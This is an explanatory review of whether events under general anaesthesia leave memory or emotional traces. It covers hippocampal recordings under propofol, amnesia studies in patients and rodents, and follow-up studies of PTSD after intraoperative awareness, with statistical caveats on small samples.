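Four patients heard a podcast of people telling stories. The researchers represented each word as a list of numbers, with similar lists for words with similar meanings, so "dog" is closer to "cat" than to "pen." They used these lists to predict how strongly each neuron would fire at a word it hadn't been tested on, and the predictions were better than chance. The neurons' firing also varied with a word's part of speech, and distinguished nouns from other words especially well.

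This result is stronger than the one with tones, but still modest. In the preprint, when only two patients had heard the podcast, Katlowitz and colleagues could tell whether a word belonged to a given category of meaning about 60% of the time, and whether it was a given part of speech about 57% of the time. Chance was again 50%. They later told the referees that the findings had replicated in two more patients.

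A referee suggested that the neurons might be tracking something simpler than meaning. For example, if speakers tend to pause longer after nouns than after verbs, a neuron sensitive to pauses would seem to recognize nouns. The team had already shown that the predictions worked for words that appeared only once in the analysis, which makes it harder to explain the result by the sound of particular words. They also found similar patterns in added recordings from 10 people who heard the same podcasts while awake. These were different people with a different type of electrode, so the comparison is useful but rough.

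The claim that drew the most attention was that the neurons predicted upcoming words. Baylor College of Medicine's *Researchers discover advanced language processing in the unconscious human brain* quotes Sheth as saying that the brain "appears to anticipate what comes next in a story." But neurons can carry information about the next word without predicting it, because neighboring words in ordinary speech are related. After "she poured a cup of," the next word is probably a drink, so any neural activity that reflects the first five words will carry some information about the sixth. The team accepted this in their reply to the referees and added a note that the results don't necessarily imply active prediction. A referee also thought it suspicious that future words seemed easier to decode in anesthetized patients than in awake ones, which might mean that the data were noisy.

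If hippocampal neurons respond to speech in much the same way whether or not a person is conscious, we can't use their activity to tell whether a patient is consciously listening. The activity could reflect either unconscious processing or an undetected awakening, and BIS can't reliably distinguish the two.

The findings make the results of the word experiments more plausible. If the hippocampus can process the word *motard* under propofol, it is less surprising that some patients later complete MOT with it. Janna Helfrich, a Yale anesthesiologist who wasn't involved in the study, made this connection to Scientific American. However, the surgeons at Baylor had stopped cutting while the tones and stories played, whereas Deeprose and colleagues found memory only for words played during surgery. The recordings also cover only one drug and one brain region, as Baylor College of Medicine acknowledges.

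### Which surprises the brain still detects

An odd tone is surprising because it differs from the tone just before it and because it's rare in the series as a whole. A brain could notice the difference just by comparing neighboring sounds, but noticing the rarity requires keeping track of a pattern for longer.

Nourski, Steinschneider and colleagues (2025), in *Modulation of Auditory Novelty Processing by Dexmedetomidine and Natural Sleep*, distinguished two kinds of surprise. They played groups of five vowels to people who already had electrodes in their brains to locate the source of their seizures. The first four vowels in each group were the same, and the fifth either matched them or differed. The last vowel in "ah ah ah ah ee" is a *local* surprise. If the listener hears that group repeatedly, a rare "ah ah ah ah ah" is a *global* surprise, even though all its vowels are the same.

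Seven people heard the vowels before receiving dexmedetomidine, while lightly sedated, and after a larger dose had made them unresponsive. Five people, including one from the first group, heard them while awake, drowsy and asleep during the day.

Even light sedation sharply reduced the brain's response to global surprises. Responses to local surprises weakened more gradually. When people stopped responding, these local responses disappeared outside the auditory cortex but persisted within it. Sleep had similar effects, as did propofol in the same laboratory's earlier work. So the auditory cortex keeps comparing neighboring sounds after a person stops responding, but the rest of the brain seems to stop registering the differences. Nourski and colleagues caution that unresponsive people might have been dreaming, so the pattern is associated with unresponsiveness but hasn't been shown to indicate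 unconsciousness.

This is hard to reconcile with the Baylor study, in which the hippocampus, far from the auditory cortex, still distinguished odd tones under propofol. One of the Baylor referees suggested that two partly independent systems might be involved, with pattern recognition in the hippocampus surviving anesthesia and processing across the cortex depending more on consciousness. Alternatively, Neuropixels probes might pick up signals from single neurons that larger electrodes average away. Or the Baylor effect, which was barely above chance, might not replicate in more patients.

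We also can't tell from the Baylor tones which kind of surprise the hippocampus detected, because the odd tones were usually both locally and globally surprising. Playing groups of vowels to patients with hippocampal probes would help separate the two. If the neurons responded to a globally rare group that contained no local change, simple adaptation to a repeated sound would be a much less likely explanation.

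### Processing without storage

People can also understand a word but not remember it later. Lindsay, Adapa and colleagues (2025), in *The amnesic effects of propofol on functional connectivity in the hippocampus*, gave 25 healthy volunteers a dose of propofol too low to make most of them unconscious. The volunteers heard words before and during sedation and pressed a button to say whether each referred to something living. At least 30 minutes after the propofol stopped, they heard a mixture of old and new words and said which they recognized.

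The researchers measured recognition with *d′* (pronounced "d-prime"), which compares how often people correctly call an old word old (H, the hit rate) with how often they wrongly call a new word old (F, the false alarm rate):

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Here z converts each rate into standard deviations on a bell curve. A person who can't tell old words from new ones scores 0. The volunteers averaged 1.00 for words they had heard before sedation, which would correspond to recognizing 69% of the old words and mistaking 31% of the new ones for old. They averaged 0.26 for words heard under propofol, which would correspond to about 55% and 45%.

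Yet most of them had kept answering. Half missed no more than 2.5% of the words under sedation, and they took only about a tenth longer to respond. In standardized units, the drug's effect on memory was two and a half times as large as its effect on response time. Some surgical patients tested with the forearm technique show a similar state.

An earlier analysis of the same experiment looked for priming and found none. These volunteers had paid attention to each word and worked out its meaning, but showed no sign of implicit memory for it. That is a good reason not to infer implicit memory from the Baylor recordings, which involved a higher dose of the same drug and no deliberate attention. The result isn't conclusive, because the memory test asked people to recognize words, which may have been a poor way to detect priming. The volunteers also weren't having surgery, so they had none of the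 stress hormones that might strengthen memory.

Lindsay and colleagues also scanned the volunteers' brains at rest. Before sedation, activity in the hippocampus tended to rise and fall together with activity in the precuneus, a region near the back of the brain that is involved in memory. Propofol weakened this relationship. Earlier research suggests that propofol mainly interferes with consolidation, and the weaker link to the precuneus might be part of how it does so. The evidence is tentative because the researchers had designed the study for another purpose and the parts of the hippocampus they compared are very small for the scanner's resolution. Scans at rest also can't show how the brain processes remembered words differently from forgotten ones.

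The choice of drug probably matters. Lindsay and colleagues cite experiments in which propofol and midazolam caused profound amnesia at doses that didn't make people unconscious, while dexmedetomidine and thiopental caused only mild amnesia and fentanyl almost none. Dexmedetomidine and thiopental seem to prevent memories mostly by making people too drowsy to take in information. A patient under propofol may therefore process a good deal and quickly forget it, while a patient roused under dexmedetomidine may be more likely to remember the experience.

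The monkey experiments by Samuel, Kahana and colleagues come closer to showing storage. They recorded from neurons in the amygdala and the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex, a region on the inner surface of the frontal lobe, while conditioning sedated monkeys. The monkeys learned in fewer than half of the sessions, so the researchers could look for neural activity that occurred only when learning succeeded. They concluded that neurons in both regions signal the formation of the memory. No human study has linked the activity of neurons recorded under anesthesia to later behavior in this way.

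But the monkeys were sedated with drugs that can leave some experience intact, especially ketamine. They may have been aware of the unpleasant stimulus, so the results don't show that an unconscious brain can store a fear. Activity that accompanies learning also doesn't show where the brain keeps the memory afterwards.

### Changes caused by the drug itself

The anesthetic itself can also leave the brain different the day after surgery, whatever happened during the operation. Most of the evidence comes from animals and concerns GABA-A receptors that contain the α5 subunit. In the hippocampus, these receptors help produce tonic current, a steady inhibition that makes neurons less likely to fire. Having more of them on the surface of neurons can impair memory.

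*Targeting γ-aminobutyric acid type A receptors to mitigate perioperative neurocognitive disorders* is a 2026 review of possible treatments for memory and thinking problems after surgery. It describes animal experiments in which an hour of isoflurane raised the number of γ-aminobutyric acid type A receptors on the cell surface, along with the tonic current, for at least 24 hours. The animals also had memory problems, which a drug that reduces the receptors' activity could prevent. A single dose of etomidate, an injected anesthetic, had a similar effect for at least a week, according to *Astrocytic GABAergic signaling in perioperative neurocognitive disorders*, another 2026 review.

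It's less clear how long the changes usually last. One study found no increase in the receptors after isoflurane, and no memory problems 8 to 11 days later. Twenty minutes at a sedative dose didn't increase them either. In the mouse study *Biphasic Memory Impairment and Recovery After Sevoflurane Exposure*, receptor levels were higher two days after sevoflurane than after six days, when they were close to those of untreated mice. At two days, the difference from untreated mice narrowly missed the usual significance threshold (p = 0.063). Other experiments with sevoflurane have found raised levels for up to a week.

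Anesthetics may also change the structure of neurons. Yang, Chini and colleagues (2021) report in *Anesthetics fragment hippocampal network activity, alter spine dynamics, and affect memory consolidation* that anesthetics affect dendritic spines, the tiny protrusions on neurons where many synapses form.

None of these changes is a hidden trace of an event, because they would occur even in a patient who spent the whole operation in silence and without pain. A trace of an event should also affect a person's response to things connected with that event more than to other things. Too much background inhibition might make someone forgetful in general, but it wouldn't make her favor *motard* over other words or panic at the smell of a particular disinfectant.

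This is why the best word experiments compare played and unplayed words in people given the same anesthetic. If the drug makes everyone's memory worse, it affects both kinds of word. The drug may also hide a real trace of the played words, since many researchers test patients about a day after surgery, when this extra inhibition could still be present.

The distinction is much harder to draw for mood and general health. A patient who is anxious, sleepless and forgetful a week after an operation might be reacting to something that happened under anesthesia, but pain, inflammation, a hospital stay or the drug itself could cause the same symptoms. A scan or blood test showing that her brain had changed wouldn't identify the cause. To do that, researchers would need to compare patients like her with others who had the same drugs and surgery but not the event, and look for reactions specific to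 what had happened.

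## Emotional learning without recall in awake people and animals

It is often unclear whether surgical patients were conscious when they learned a word they can't recall. This doubt doesn't arise with people who have amnesia or with animals that are awake during a bad experience, so they offer a cleaner test of whether an emotional effect can outlast the memory of its cause.

### Patients who cannot form new memories

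The idea goes back to an anecdote that the Swiss psychologist Édouard Claparède published in 1911. He hid a pin between his fingers and pricked a patient with amnesia as he shook her hand. *The Temporal Dynamics Model of Emotional Memory Processing* recounts that she was later reluctant to shake his hand but had no specific memory of the prick.

This is weak evidence by itself. Claparède pricked only one patient, and he judged whether she was reluctant himself. She might also have vaguely remembered that something was wrong with his hand, which would be a weak factual memory rather than a purely emotional one.

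In 1995 Antoine Bechara and colleagues tested the idea with aversive conditioning. They paired certain sights and sounds with a startling noise, measured whether patients' bodies reacted to those cues, and asked which cues had come before the noise. Three patients with different brain damage gave three different results:

| Damage on both sides of the brain | Bodily reaction to the cue | Knew which cue came before the noise |
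|---|---|---|
| Amygdala | No | Yes |
| Hippocampus | Yes | No |
| Both | No | No |

The first two rows matter most because they show that each ability can survive without the other, so the two probably depend on partly separate systems. If remembering facts were simply harder than conditioning, brain damage might destroy memory for the facts first, but no patient would lose conditioning and still remember the facts. However, there was only one patient of each kind, and a bodily reaction to a cue is very different from lasting distress.

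The psychologist Merel Kindt reported a similar separation of memory and emotion in healthy volunteers, whom she taught to fear pictures of spiders by pairing the pictures with electric shocks. Volunteers who received the beta-blocker propranolol still expected a shock when they saw the picture but were no longer afraid, according to National Geographic's *Amnesiacs show that emotions linger long after memories fade*. Later attempts to repeat this effect have had mixed results.

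*Like a rolling stone*, a 2022 review of psychotherapy with amnesic patients, argues that people with profound amnesia still learn whether experiences are good or bad and make decisions accordingly, which helps them form and keep relationships.

### Feelings that outlast the memory of their cause

In *Sustained experience of emotion after loss of memory in patients with amnesia*, Feinstein, Duff and Tranel (2010) asked whether a feeling can continue after a person forgets what caused it. They showed film clips to five people with severe amnesia from hippocampal damage and to five healthy people for comparison. The clips were sad on one day, including a funeral scene from *Steel Magnolias*, and funny on another.

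Five to ten minutes after the clips, the researchers tested what people remembered. The healthy group recalled six to eight times as many details as the amnesic patients, some of whom recalled none. But all five patients still felt the emotion about half an hour after the clips ended. One woman cried for several minutes during the sad clips and later couldn't remember any details of them, but she stayed sad for well over half an hour.

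A later study found the same thing in people with Alzheimer's disease. Discover's *The memory fades the emotion remains* reports that four patients remembered nothing about the sad films. All four still felt sad after the memory test, and three were still sad half an hour later.

In the 2010 study, sadness lingered more in the amnesic patients than in the healthy group. Feinstein suggested that people who don't know why they're sad can't deal with the feeling. If he's right, giving a frightened patient a drug that makes her forget could prolong her distress, because she would still be afraid without knowing why. This is speculative. Kindt was disappointed that the researchers hadn't told some of the patients why they were sad, which would have tested Feinstein's idea directly.

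A mood that lasts half an hour also needn't be a memory. The patient's heart may still be beating fast, or stress hormones may still be in her blood, and no trace may remain once her body settles. Bechara's results are better evidence that the brain stored something, because the cue brought the reaction back. At most, the film studies suggest that someone who wakes in terror near the end of an operation and then forgets waking could be upset in the recovery room without knowing why.

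### Shocks that young rats forget

Researchers can follow rats for a larger part of their lives. In *Amnesia for early life stress does not preclude the adult development*, Poulos, Reger and colleagues (2014) put 19-day-old rats in a chamber and gave them 15 electric shocks at unpredictable times over 93 minutes. These rats were too young to keep a lasting memory of the chamber, because the hippocampus doesn't mature until a rat is about 21 to 24 days old. Other rats spent the same time in the chamber without shocks.

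The same treatment would normally leave an adult rat afraid of the chamber for life. When Poulos and colleagues tested the young rats about two months later, they had apparently forgotten it, but they still differed from the rats that had received no shocks:

| Test in adulthood | Rats that had received shocks when young |
|---|---|
| Return to the original chamber | Little or no fear |
| A single shock in a new chamber | Froze more there the next day |
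| Raised maze with open and walled arms | Spent less time in the open arms, a usual sign of anxiety |
| Smell from the original chamber | Avoided it more, but clearly on only one of four trials |
| Corticosterone (a stress hormone) over 24 hours | Higher overall, with two daily peaks instead of one |

The most convincing result is the stronger fear after a single new shock, which appeared in two groups of rats tested in different orders. The second group received the new shock before returning to the original chamber and, unlike the first group, froze there. But they froze only about as much as the first group did in a new chamber. Poulos and colleagues therefore concluded that fear had spread from the recent shock, not that the old memory had returned.

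Some of the other results are less reliable. The maze test had only six rats in each group. The shocked rats also had more receptors for corticosterone in the amygdala, but the stated p-value of 0.007 doesn't match the test statistic beside it, which gives about 0.03.

On this evidence, an animal can forget an event and still respond more strongly to the next bad one. This kind of hidden trace would be very hard to recognize in a surgical patient. Unlike panic at the smell of disinfectant, a bad reaction to a car accident three years after an operation gives no clue that the operation contributed to it.

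The effect also depends on age. Poulos and colleagues cite work in which rats shocked at 8 to 12 days old learned *less* fear as adults. Callaghan and Richardson (2013), in *Early experiences and the development of emotional learning systems in rats*, point out that infant animals forget fears quickly and are less likely to relapse after unlearning one. This should make them resilient, unless chronic stress makes their fear systems mature early.

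An earlier experiment from the same laboratory is more relevant to anesthetized adults because it used adult rats rather than infants. The researchers gave the rats AP-5, which blocks NMDA receptors, as ketamine does. The drug blocked their memory of the traumatic shocks, but they still learned new fears more strongly afterwards. By contrast, a high enough dose of isoflurane suppressed this stronger fear learning in rats. So drugs that cause similar amnesia may differ in how well they protect an animal from lasting effects.

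### Memories that only direct stimulation brings back

A mouse that doesn't freeze may never have learned to fear the place, may have learned but failed to store the memory, or may have stored it but be unable to retrieve it. Its behavior would be the same in each case. *Synaptic Ensemble Underlying the Selection and Consolidation of Neuronal Circuits during Learning* raises this problem about memory research in general. In 2015 Tomás Ryan, Susumu Tonegawa and colleagues found a way to tell whether the memory was still there.

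Researchers altered mice so that neurons active during learning would later respond to blue light. The mice received shocks in a chamber and then, immediately, an injection of anisomycin, a drug that stops cells from making the proteins they need to strengthen their connections. The next day, these mice froze much less in the chamber than mice injected with salt water, which would usually be taken to mean that they had forgotten the shocks.

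The researchers then put the mice in a different chamber and shone blue light on the marked neurons in the hippocampus. The mice froze as much as mice that had never received anisomycin. When they returned to the original chamber a day later, they still seemed to have forgotten it. The light had no such effect on mice whose neurons had been marked in a chamber where nothing bad had happened, so the light itself wasn't frightening.

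Anisomycin had prevented the marked neurons from strengthening their synapses, but they were still connected to other neurons that had been active during the shock. The pattern of connections may therefore store the memory, while the strength of the synapses affects how easily an ordinary reminder can trigger it. An engram is the group of neurons that holds a particular memory, and Roy, Muralidhar and colleagues (2018), in *Silent memory engrams as the basis for retrograde amnesia*, call a memory like this one a silent engram.

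The same method works on memories that animals forget naturally. *Immune activation state modulates infant engram expression across development* describes mice that received shocks at 17 days old. At 63 days old, they froze when light was shone on the neurons marked in infancy. The rats that Poulos and colleagues tested might likewise have kept some memory of the chamber that returning to it couldn't bring back.

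Ryan goes further in *Where is the engram* and thinks many people with amnesia from a stroke, a head injury or Alzheimer's disease have probably lost access to memories that still exist. That's a large extrapolation from mice tested about a week after a shock. The light may also do more than reactivate a memory. *Engram cell vulnerability in neurodegeneration*, a 2026 review, notes that this kind of stimulation changes the activity of unmarked neurons nearby.

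A more practical objection is that if only a laser can bring back a memory, the memory probably won't trouble the animal. It could do harm only if something in ordinary life, such as a smell or a drug, could reactivate it in the same way.

### Fear that returns with the drug

Jovasevic, Corcoran and colleagues (2015), in *GABAergic mechanisms regulated by miR-33 encode state-dependent fear*, found that they could do this in mice by infusing the hippocampus with gaboxadol, a drug that stimulates GABA receptors outside the synapses. A memory is state-dependent if an animal retrieves it best when its brain is in the same state as when the memory formed. Jelena Radulovic, who led the work, said they had made the mice "a little inebriated," according to IBTimes UK's *Unlocking traumatic memories*.

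In *How Traumatic Memories Are Buried*, Dean describes mice that received a drug and then a shock in a box. They showed no fear of the box once the drug had worn off, but froze there when they received the drug again. Their brains must have stored the memory but been unable to retrieve it without the drug.

An earlier experiment with the same drug had a somewhat different result. *Acutely increasing δGABAA receptor activity impairs memory and inhibits synaptic plasticity* reports that gaboxadol impaired mice's fear of a chamber but not their fear of a tone. State dependence can't fully explain this, because the drugged mice already froze less during training, so the drug may have weakened the learning itself as well as later access to it. The mice also received the drug by injection, so it may have acted well beyond the hippocampus.

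State-dependent fear may be the most relevant of these animal results to surgery, because propofol and sevoflurane also act on GABA-A receptors. A patient might seem fine for years and then panic when she receives a similar drug for another operation. Merikle and Daneman suspected that memory for words works similarly. But the mice were awake when they were shocked, so the experiment doesn't show that fear learned at a full anesthetic dose would behave the same way. State-dependent fear would also be hard to notice in patients, since many people are frightened before an operation and the anesthetic soon makes them unconscious.

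Northwestern University's *How traumatic memories hide in the brain, and how to retrieve them* (2015) connected the finding to adults who can't consciously remember childhood abuse. Dean notes that many scientists doubt people repress traumatic memories. This experiment gives them little reason to change their minds, because the researchers used a drug to put the mice's brains into the unusual state and didn't test whether an overwhelming experience alone could do so.

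### When amnesia seems to protect

In studies of head injury, people who can't remember the event, such as a car crash, often seem less likely to develop PTSD. If forgotten events often left emotional traces, many of these people should develop it anyway. Poulos and colleagues acknowledge the argument that not remembering a trauma may be protective, and they call the link between memory and PTSD controversial.

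These studies deserve a lot of weight because they concern people and real traumas, but forgetting may not be what protects these people. Someone who loses consciousness on impact may never experience the worst of the crash, so she has less to be traumatized by. Doctors also look for flashbacks, and a person is unlikely to have vivid flashbacks to a scene she can't remember. She might fall short of the diagnosis even if she avoids cars and startles at horns. Doctors may also attribute her poor sleep and irritability to the brain injury.

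The protection isn't complete, either. UCLA Health's *PTSD can develop even without memory of the trauma, psychologists report* cites at least six reports of people who developed something like PTSD after a brain-damaging event they couldn't recall. These cases suggest that this can happen, but they don't show how often. They also don't prove that the event itself left an emotional trace, because someone can come to fear a crash after hearing about it from relatives or living with the injuries.

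The psychiatrist John Krystal, who edits the journal that published the rat study, said people's thoughts about a trauma may not match how they feel about it. University at Albany's *UAlbany Study* quotes his suggestion that doctors could measure physiological arousal as well as asking questions. If people with no memory of a crash reacted more strongly to the sound of brakes than to equally unpleasant sounds, that would be better evidence than a questionnaire, though it still wouldn't rule out fears they acquired later.

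Partial amnesia may be worse than complete amnesia. People with PTSD often remember the most frightening moments vividly but have gaps in their memory of the surroundings. *Preventing and treating PTSD-like memory by trauma contextualization* describes a theory that these gaps help keep the disorder going. A person who can't connect the fear to a particular place and time may feel it whenever something resembles part of the event. On this theory, a surgical patient who remembers only pressure in her throat and a man's voice could be worse off than one who remembers the whole episode or none of it.

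A brain can therefore retain emotional learning that the person or animal can't report. But the people and animals in these experiments were awake during the emotional event, and their amnesia came from brain damage, immaturity or a drug that left them conscious. They are much more like a patient who wakes during surgery and later forgets it than like an adequately anesthetized patient. Adequate anesthesia may prevent the emotional learning itself, as higher doses of isoflurane largely do in rats.

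## Post-traumatic stress in patients who remember being awake

Patients who remember waking during an operation can say what happened, so researchers can follow them for years and compare them with other surgical patients. The results vary widely: in one study, more than half of these patients had PTSD nearly two decades later, while in another they were doing about as well as anyone else. Much of the variation comes from how researchers found the patients and what they counted as PTSD.

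### What patients report

In *Patient experiences and psychological consequences of AAGA* (accidental awareness during general anaesthesia), Pandit, Wang and Andrade describe a 2007 study by Samuelsson and colleagues of 46 people who had been awake. About seven in ten had heard something, and about as many had felt touch. Just under half had felt pain. More than half had felt helpless or afraid, 43% had panicked, and two-thirds had tried to let someone know they were awake.

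In a study of 11,785 patients, 36% of those who had been aware reported pain. Sandhu and Dash (2009), in *Awareness During Anaesthesia*, note that this ranged from a sore throat to pain at the incision.

Patients often remember remarks that mattered to them. One recalled hearing "It's a boy." Patients interviewed by Schwender and colleagues in 1998 recalled "how can a man be so fat" and "This woman is lost anyhow."

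Some memories are fairly harmless. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Is hyperlipidemia a potential protective factor against intraoperative awareness in cardiac surgery?*, interviewed 1,874 heart patients in Beijing and confirmed awareness in 46. They used the Michigan Awareness Classification, which has five classes (sounds, touch, pain, paralysis, and paralysis with pain) and adds the letter D for distress. Thirty-nine of the 46 were in the sound or touch classes. One man remembered a surgeon explaining something in a Tangshan accent, and a woman heard the surgeon praise two nurses.

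The classification is a rough guide to how much someone suffered. Eleven of the 46 were classified as distressed, and eight of those eleven had reported only sounds or touch. But seven of the eight had also mentioned nausea, which the researchers counted as a source of distress. A woman who felt severe pain and couldn't move was not given a D, the code for distress.

Paralysis is often the most frightening part. A patient who tries to move and can't may not know that she has received a muscle relaxant, or that it will wear off, and may conclude that she is dying. Pandit and colleagues cite experiments on volunteers who were paralyzed while awake and knew what to expect. The paralysis itself didn't necessarily upset them, though feeling unable to breathe tended to. This suggests that understanding the situation helps, but a volunteer also has much less to fear than a patient in surgery.

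### What predicts lasting harm

Distress during the episode is the most consistent predictor of lasting psychological harm. Samuelsson and colleagues found more late psychological symptoms in patients who had reacted emotionally at the time. In the UK national audit, 55 of 70 distressed patients had moderate or severe lasting effects, compared with 2 of 68 others. These figures probably exaggerate the link somewhat, because patients described their distress afterwards, sometimes years later. Someone who now has nightmares about an operation may remember it as more terrifying than she otherwise would.

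Dissociation means feeling detached from one's body or surroundings, as if the event were unreal or happening to someone else. In *Awareness under anesthesia and the development of posttraumatic stress disorder*, Osterman, Hopper and colleagues (2001) found that people who had dissociated around the time of surgery were more likely to have PTSD.

Whitlock, Rodebaugh and colleagues (2015), in *Psychological sequelae of surgery in a prospective cohort of patients*, found the same in a larger study that included patients who hadn't been aware. Five other factors independently predicted PTSD symptoms:

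- believing during surgery that one's life was in danger
- awareness itself
- earlier PTSD symptoms
- earlier mental health treatment
- poor social support

They suggested that a bad experience might lead to dissociation, which then leads to symptoms. That's plausible, but they asked about dissociation and symptoms in the same follow-up, so they couldn't establish which came first.

*Awareness during anesthesia*, a 2009 review of published cases, linked lasting complaints, such as poor sleep and fear of future anesthetics, to being unable to move, feeling helpless or weak, and hearing noises or voices. Neither this list nor Whitlock and colleagues' list includes pain. The rat experiments used painful shocks, but for people, feeling trapped and in danger may matter at least as much as pain, for example when a patient hears that she is "lost anyhow", meaning that she is going to die.

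Some patients have symptoms for weeks and others for the rest of their lives. Pandit and colleagues describe patients who became depressed or developed phobias with no obvious connection to the operation. Symptoms may not appear until the patient needs surgery again.

### What the follow-up studies found

Osterman and colleagues studied 16 people who reported having been awake during a past operation and 10 who had general anesthesia without waking. They assessed PTSD with the Clinician-Administered PTSD Scale (CAPS), a structured interview that many researchers treat as the standard for diagnosis. The operations had taken place an average of 17.9 years earlier. Nine of the 16 still had PTSD, and none of the 10 did.

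Samuelsson and colleagues looked for a less selected group by asking 2,681 consecutive patients who were due to have general anesthesia whether they had ever been awake during an earlier operation. Ninety-eight thought they had, and the researchers interviewed 79 of them by telephone. Three assessors then rejected 33 accounts, including four from operations under regional anesthesia, which isn't meant to make patients unconscious. Of the remaining 46 patients, 15 had experienced late symptoms such as anxiety, nightmares or flashbacks. The symptoms lasted more than two months in six patients, and only one had a diagnosis of PTSD.

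Other researchers started with patients whose awareness was identified soon after surgery. *Awareness 1960 – 2001* describes 18 patients who had been aware and one who had been accidentally paralyzed. Four of the 19 had psychological symptoms, but all four said they had recovered within three weeks, which proved too optimistic. Lennmarken and colleagues approached the 18 aware patients again about two years after their operations and reported the results in 2002. Only nine took part, and four of them were severely disabled by psychological problems.

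In *Posttraumatic stress disorder in aware patients from the B-aware trial*, Leslie, Chan and colleagues (2010) tried to trace 13 patients with confirmed awareness from a trial of BIS monitoring. They matched each surviving patient with four others from the trial by age, sex, hospital, and the type and date of surgery. Five of the seven aware patients they assessed had developed PTSD, compared with three of 25 matched patients.

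Whitlock and colleagues combined patients from three later prevention trials. They matched 68 patients with definite or possible awareness to 418 who said they had not been aware, and contacted them a median of two years after surgery.

Laukkala, Ranta and colleagues (2014), in *Long-Term Psychosocial Outcomes after Intraoperative Awareness with Recall*, compared nine Finnish patients with matched controls a median of 17.2 years after the patients had been awake during surgery. According to Medical News Today, the researchers found no sign of long-term effects on the patients' psychological and social well-being.

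| Study | How researchers found the cases | Aware patients assessed | Time since surgery | Assessment | PTSD in aware patients | PTSD in comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Osterman and colleagues | People who reported a past episode | 16 | Mean 17.9 years | CAPS interview | 9 of 16 (56%) | 0 of 10 |
| Lennmarken and colleagues | Interviews after surgery | 9 of 18 | About 2 years | Interview | 4 of 9 (44%) severely disabled | No comparison group |
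| Samuelsson and colleagues | Questions to patients awaiting another operation | 46 | Varied | Telephone interview about seven symptoms | 1 of 46 (2%) | No comparison group |
| Leslie and colleagues | Interviews in a prevention trial | 7 of 13 | Several years | CAPS interview | 5 of 7 (71%) | 3 of 25 (12%) |
| Laukkala and colleagues | Patients with confirmed awareness | 9 | Median 17.2 years | Assessment of PTSD and well-being | No apparent excess | Matched controls |
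| Whitlock and colleagues | Interviews in three prevention trials | 35 of 68 | Median 2 years | Symptom checklist, with a stricter check of the pattern of symptoms | 5 of 35 (14%) | 14 of 184 (7.6%) |

### Who takes part

Osterman and colleagues and Laukkala and colleagues assessed patients almost the same length of time after surgery but reached opposite conclusions, so recovery over the years can't easily explain the difference. Recruitment might explain it. If researchers look for people who say they once woke during surgery, those who still have nightmares have more reason to come forward than those who were little affected. A rate of 56% among people who report a past episode could therefore be compatible with a much lower rate among everyone who has one.

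Samuelsson and colleagues' method avoids this problem but creates the opposite one. They recruited people who were about to have another operation, so they would never have asked someone who was too frightened to have any more surgery. *Awareness 1960 – 2001* points out that people traumatized during surgery may avoid health care providers and be reluctant to discuss the experience. For the same reason, the patients a hospital research team most needs to hear from may not answer its letter.

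It's better to identify patients soon after surgery and then follow all of them. But researchers who did this lost about half of their aware patients before the final assessment:

| Study | Rate among patients assessed | Rate if nobody missing was affected | Rate if everyone missing was affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lennmarken and colleagues | 44% | 22% | 72% |
| Leslie and colleagues | 71% | 38% | 85% |
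| Whitlock and colleagues | 14% | 7% | 56% |

The true rate is unlikely to be at either extreme. Some patients were missing because they had died, and others may have declined because they felt fine. Still, even in the largest of these studies, the true rate could be well above or below the published one.

### How little seven patients can show

Recall is so rare that researchers have to interview thousands of patients to find a few cases. Al Jabri, Burad and Al Moosa (2024), in *Incidence, Associated Factors, and Behavioral Consequences of Intraoperative Awareness and Dreams*, followed 300 patients in Oman and found awareness in one (0.3%). At the usual rate of one or two cases per thousand, researchers would have to interview at least 25,000 patients to find 50 who remembered being awake, and might then lose half of those 50 to follow-up.

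Leslie and colleagues' seven patients show how uncertain such small samples are. Five of the seven had PTSD, or 71%. Let *p* be the rate that researchers would find if they could assess every patient like these. The chance of finding at least five cases in a random sample of seven is:

P(5 or more) = 21p⁵(1 − p)² + 7p⁶(1 − p) + p⁷

The three terms are the chances of exactly five, six and seven cases. There are 21 ways to choose which five of the seven patients have PTSD, and seven ways to choose which six do. The lower limit of a 95% confidence interval is the rate at which five or more cases would occur only 2.5% of the time. Setting the expression equal to 0.025 gives *p* = 0.29.

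The upper limit is the rate at which a result this low or lower would occur only 2.5% of the time:

P(5 or fewer) = 1 − 7p⁶(1 − p) − p⁷ = 0.025

This gives *p* = 0.96, so the confidence interval runs from 29% to 96%. The interval accounts only for random sampling error. If patients with PTSD were more or less willing to take part than the others, the true rate could be outside it.

The study is decent evidence that awareness raises the risk of PTSD. If awareness made no difference, a gap this large between the aware patients and the 25 matched patients would occur by chance in about one in 200 such studies. The 71% figure, however, is poor evidence of how many aware patients develop PTSD.

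The reassuring results also come from small samples. Even if researchers found no PTSD among nine patients, the confidence interval would extend up to 34%, so Laukkala and colleagues' study is compatible with the 14% that Whitlock and colleagues found. Laukkala and colleagues' study is evidence against the idea that most people who wake during surgery are still ill many years later, but it is too small to show that almost all of them recover.

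### Symptoms, diagnoses and the effects of surgery

Some of the highest figures are for symptoms rather than PTSD. Whitlock and colleagues used the PTSD Checklist-Specific, on which patients rate how much symptoms related to a particular event have bothered them. Of the 35 aware patients who completed it, 15 (43%) scored above the cutoff used for screening civilians. Only five of those 15, or 14% of all 35, also had the range of symptoms that a diagnosis requires. Some later articles mistakenly quote the 43% as the proportion who met the criteria for PTSD.

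Even the lower figure, 14%, is based on a pattern of answers rather than a clinician's diagnosis. But the ten patients who scored above the cutoff without having the full pattern may still have been unwell. Someone who sleeps badly and avoids hospitals has been harmed even if she doesn't meet every criterion.

Surgery can also be traumatic without awareness. Patients may be in severe pain, spend days in intensive care, or learn that they have a life-threatening disease. Among the patients who said they had not been aware, 16% scored above Whitlock and colleagues' cutoff and 7.6% had the full pattern. If the two groups were otherwise alike, about half of the aware patients with the full pattern might have developed it anyway.

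That calculation is uncertain, though, because with only 35 aware patients, chance could easily explain the gap between 14% and 7.6%, although it is much less likely to explain the gap between 43% and 16%. The study therefore gives good evidence that awareness leads to more symptoms, but only suggestive evidence that it leads to more PTSD in the strict sense. The patients also came from trials that mostly enrolled people at high risk of awareness, many of whom were seriously ill, so 7.6% is probably too high for people having minor operations.

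Whitlock and colleagues included possible as well as definite cases of awareness, and some of the possible cases may have been dreams or memories of the recovery room. Including people who were never awake during surgery would make awareness look less harmful than it is.

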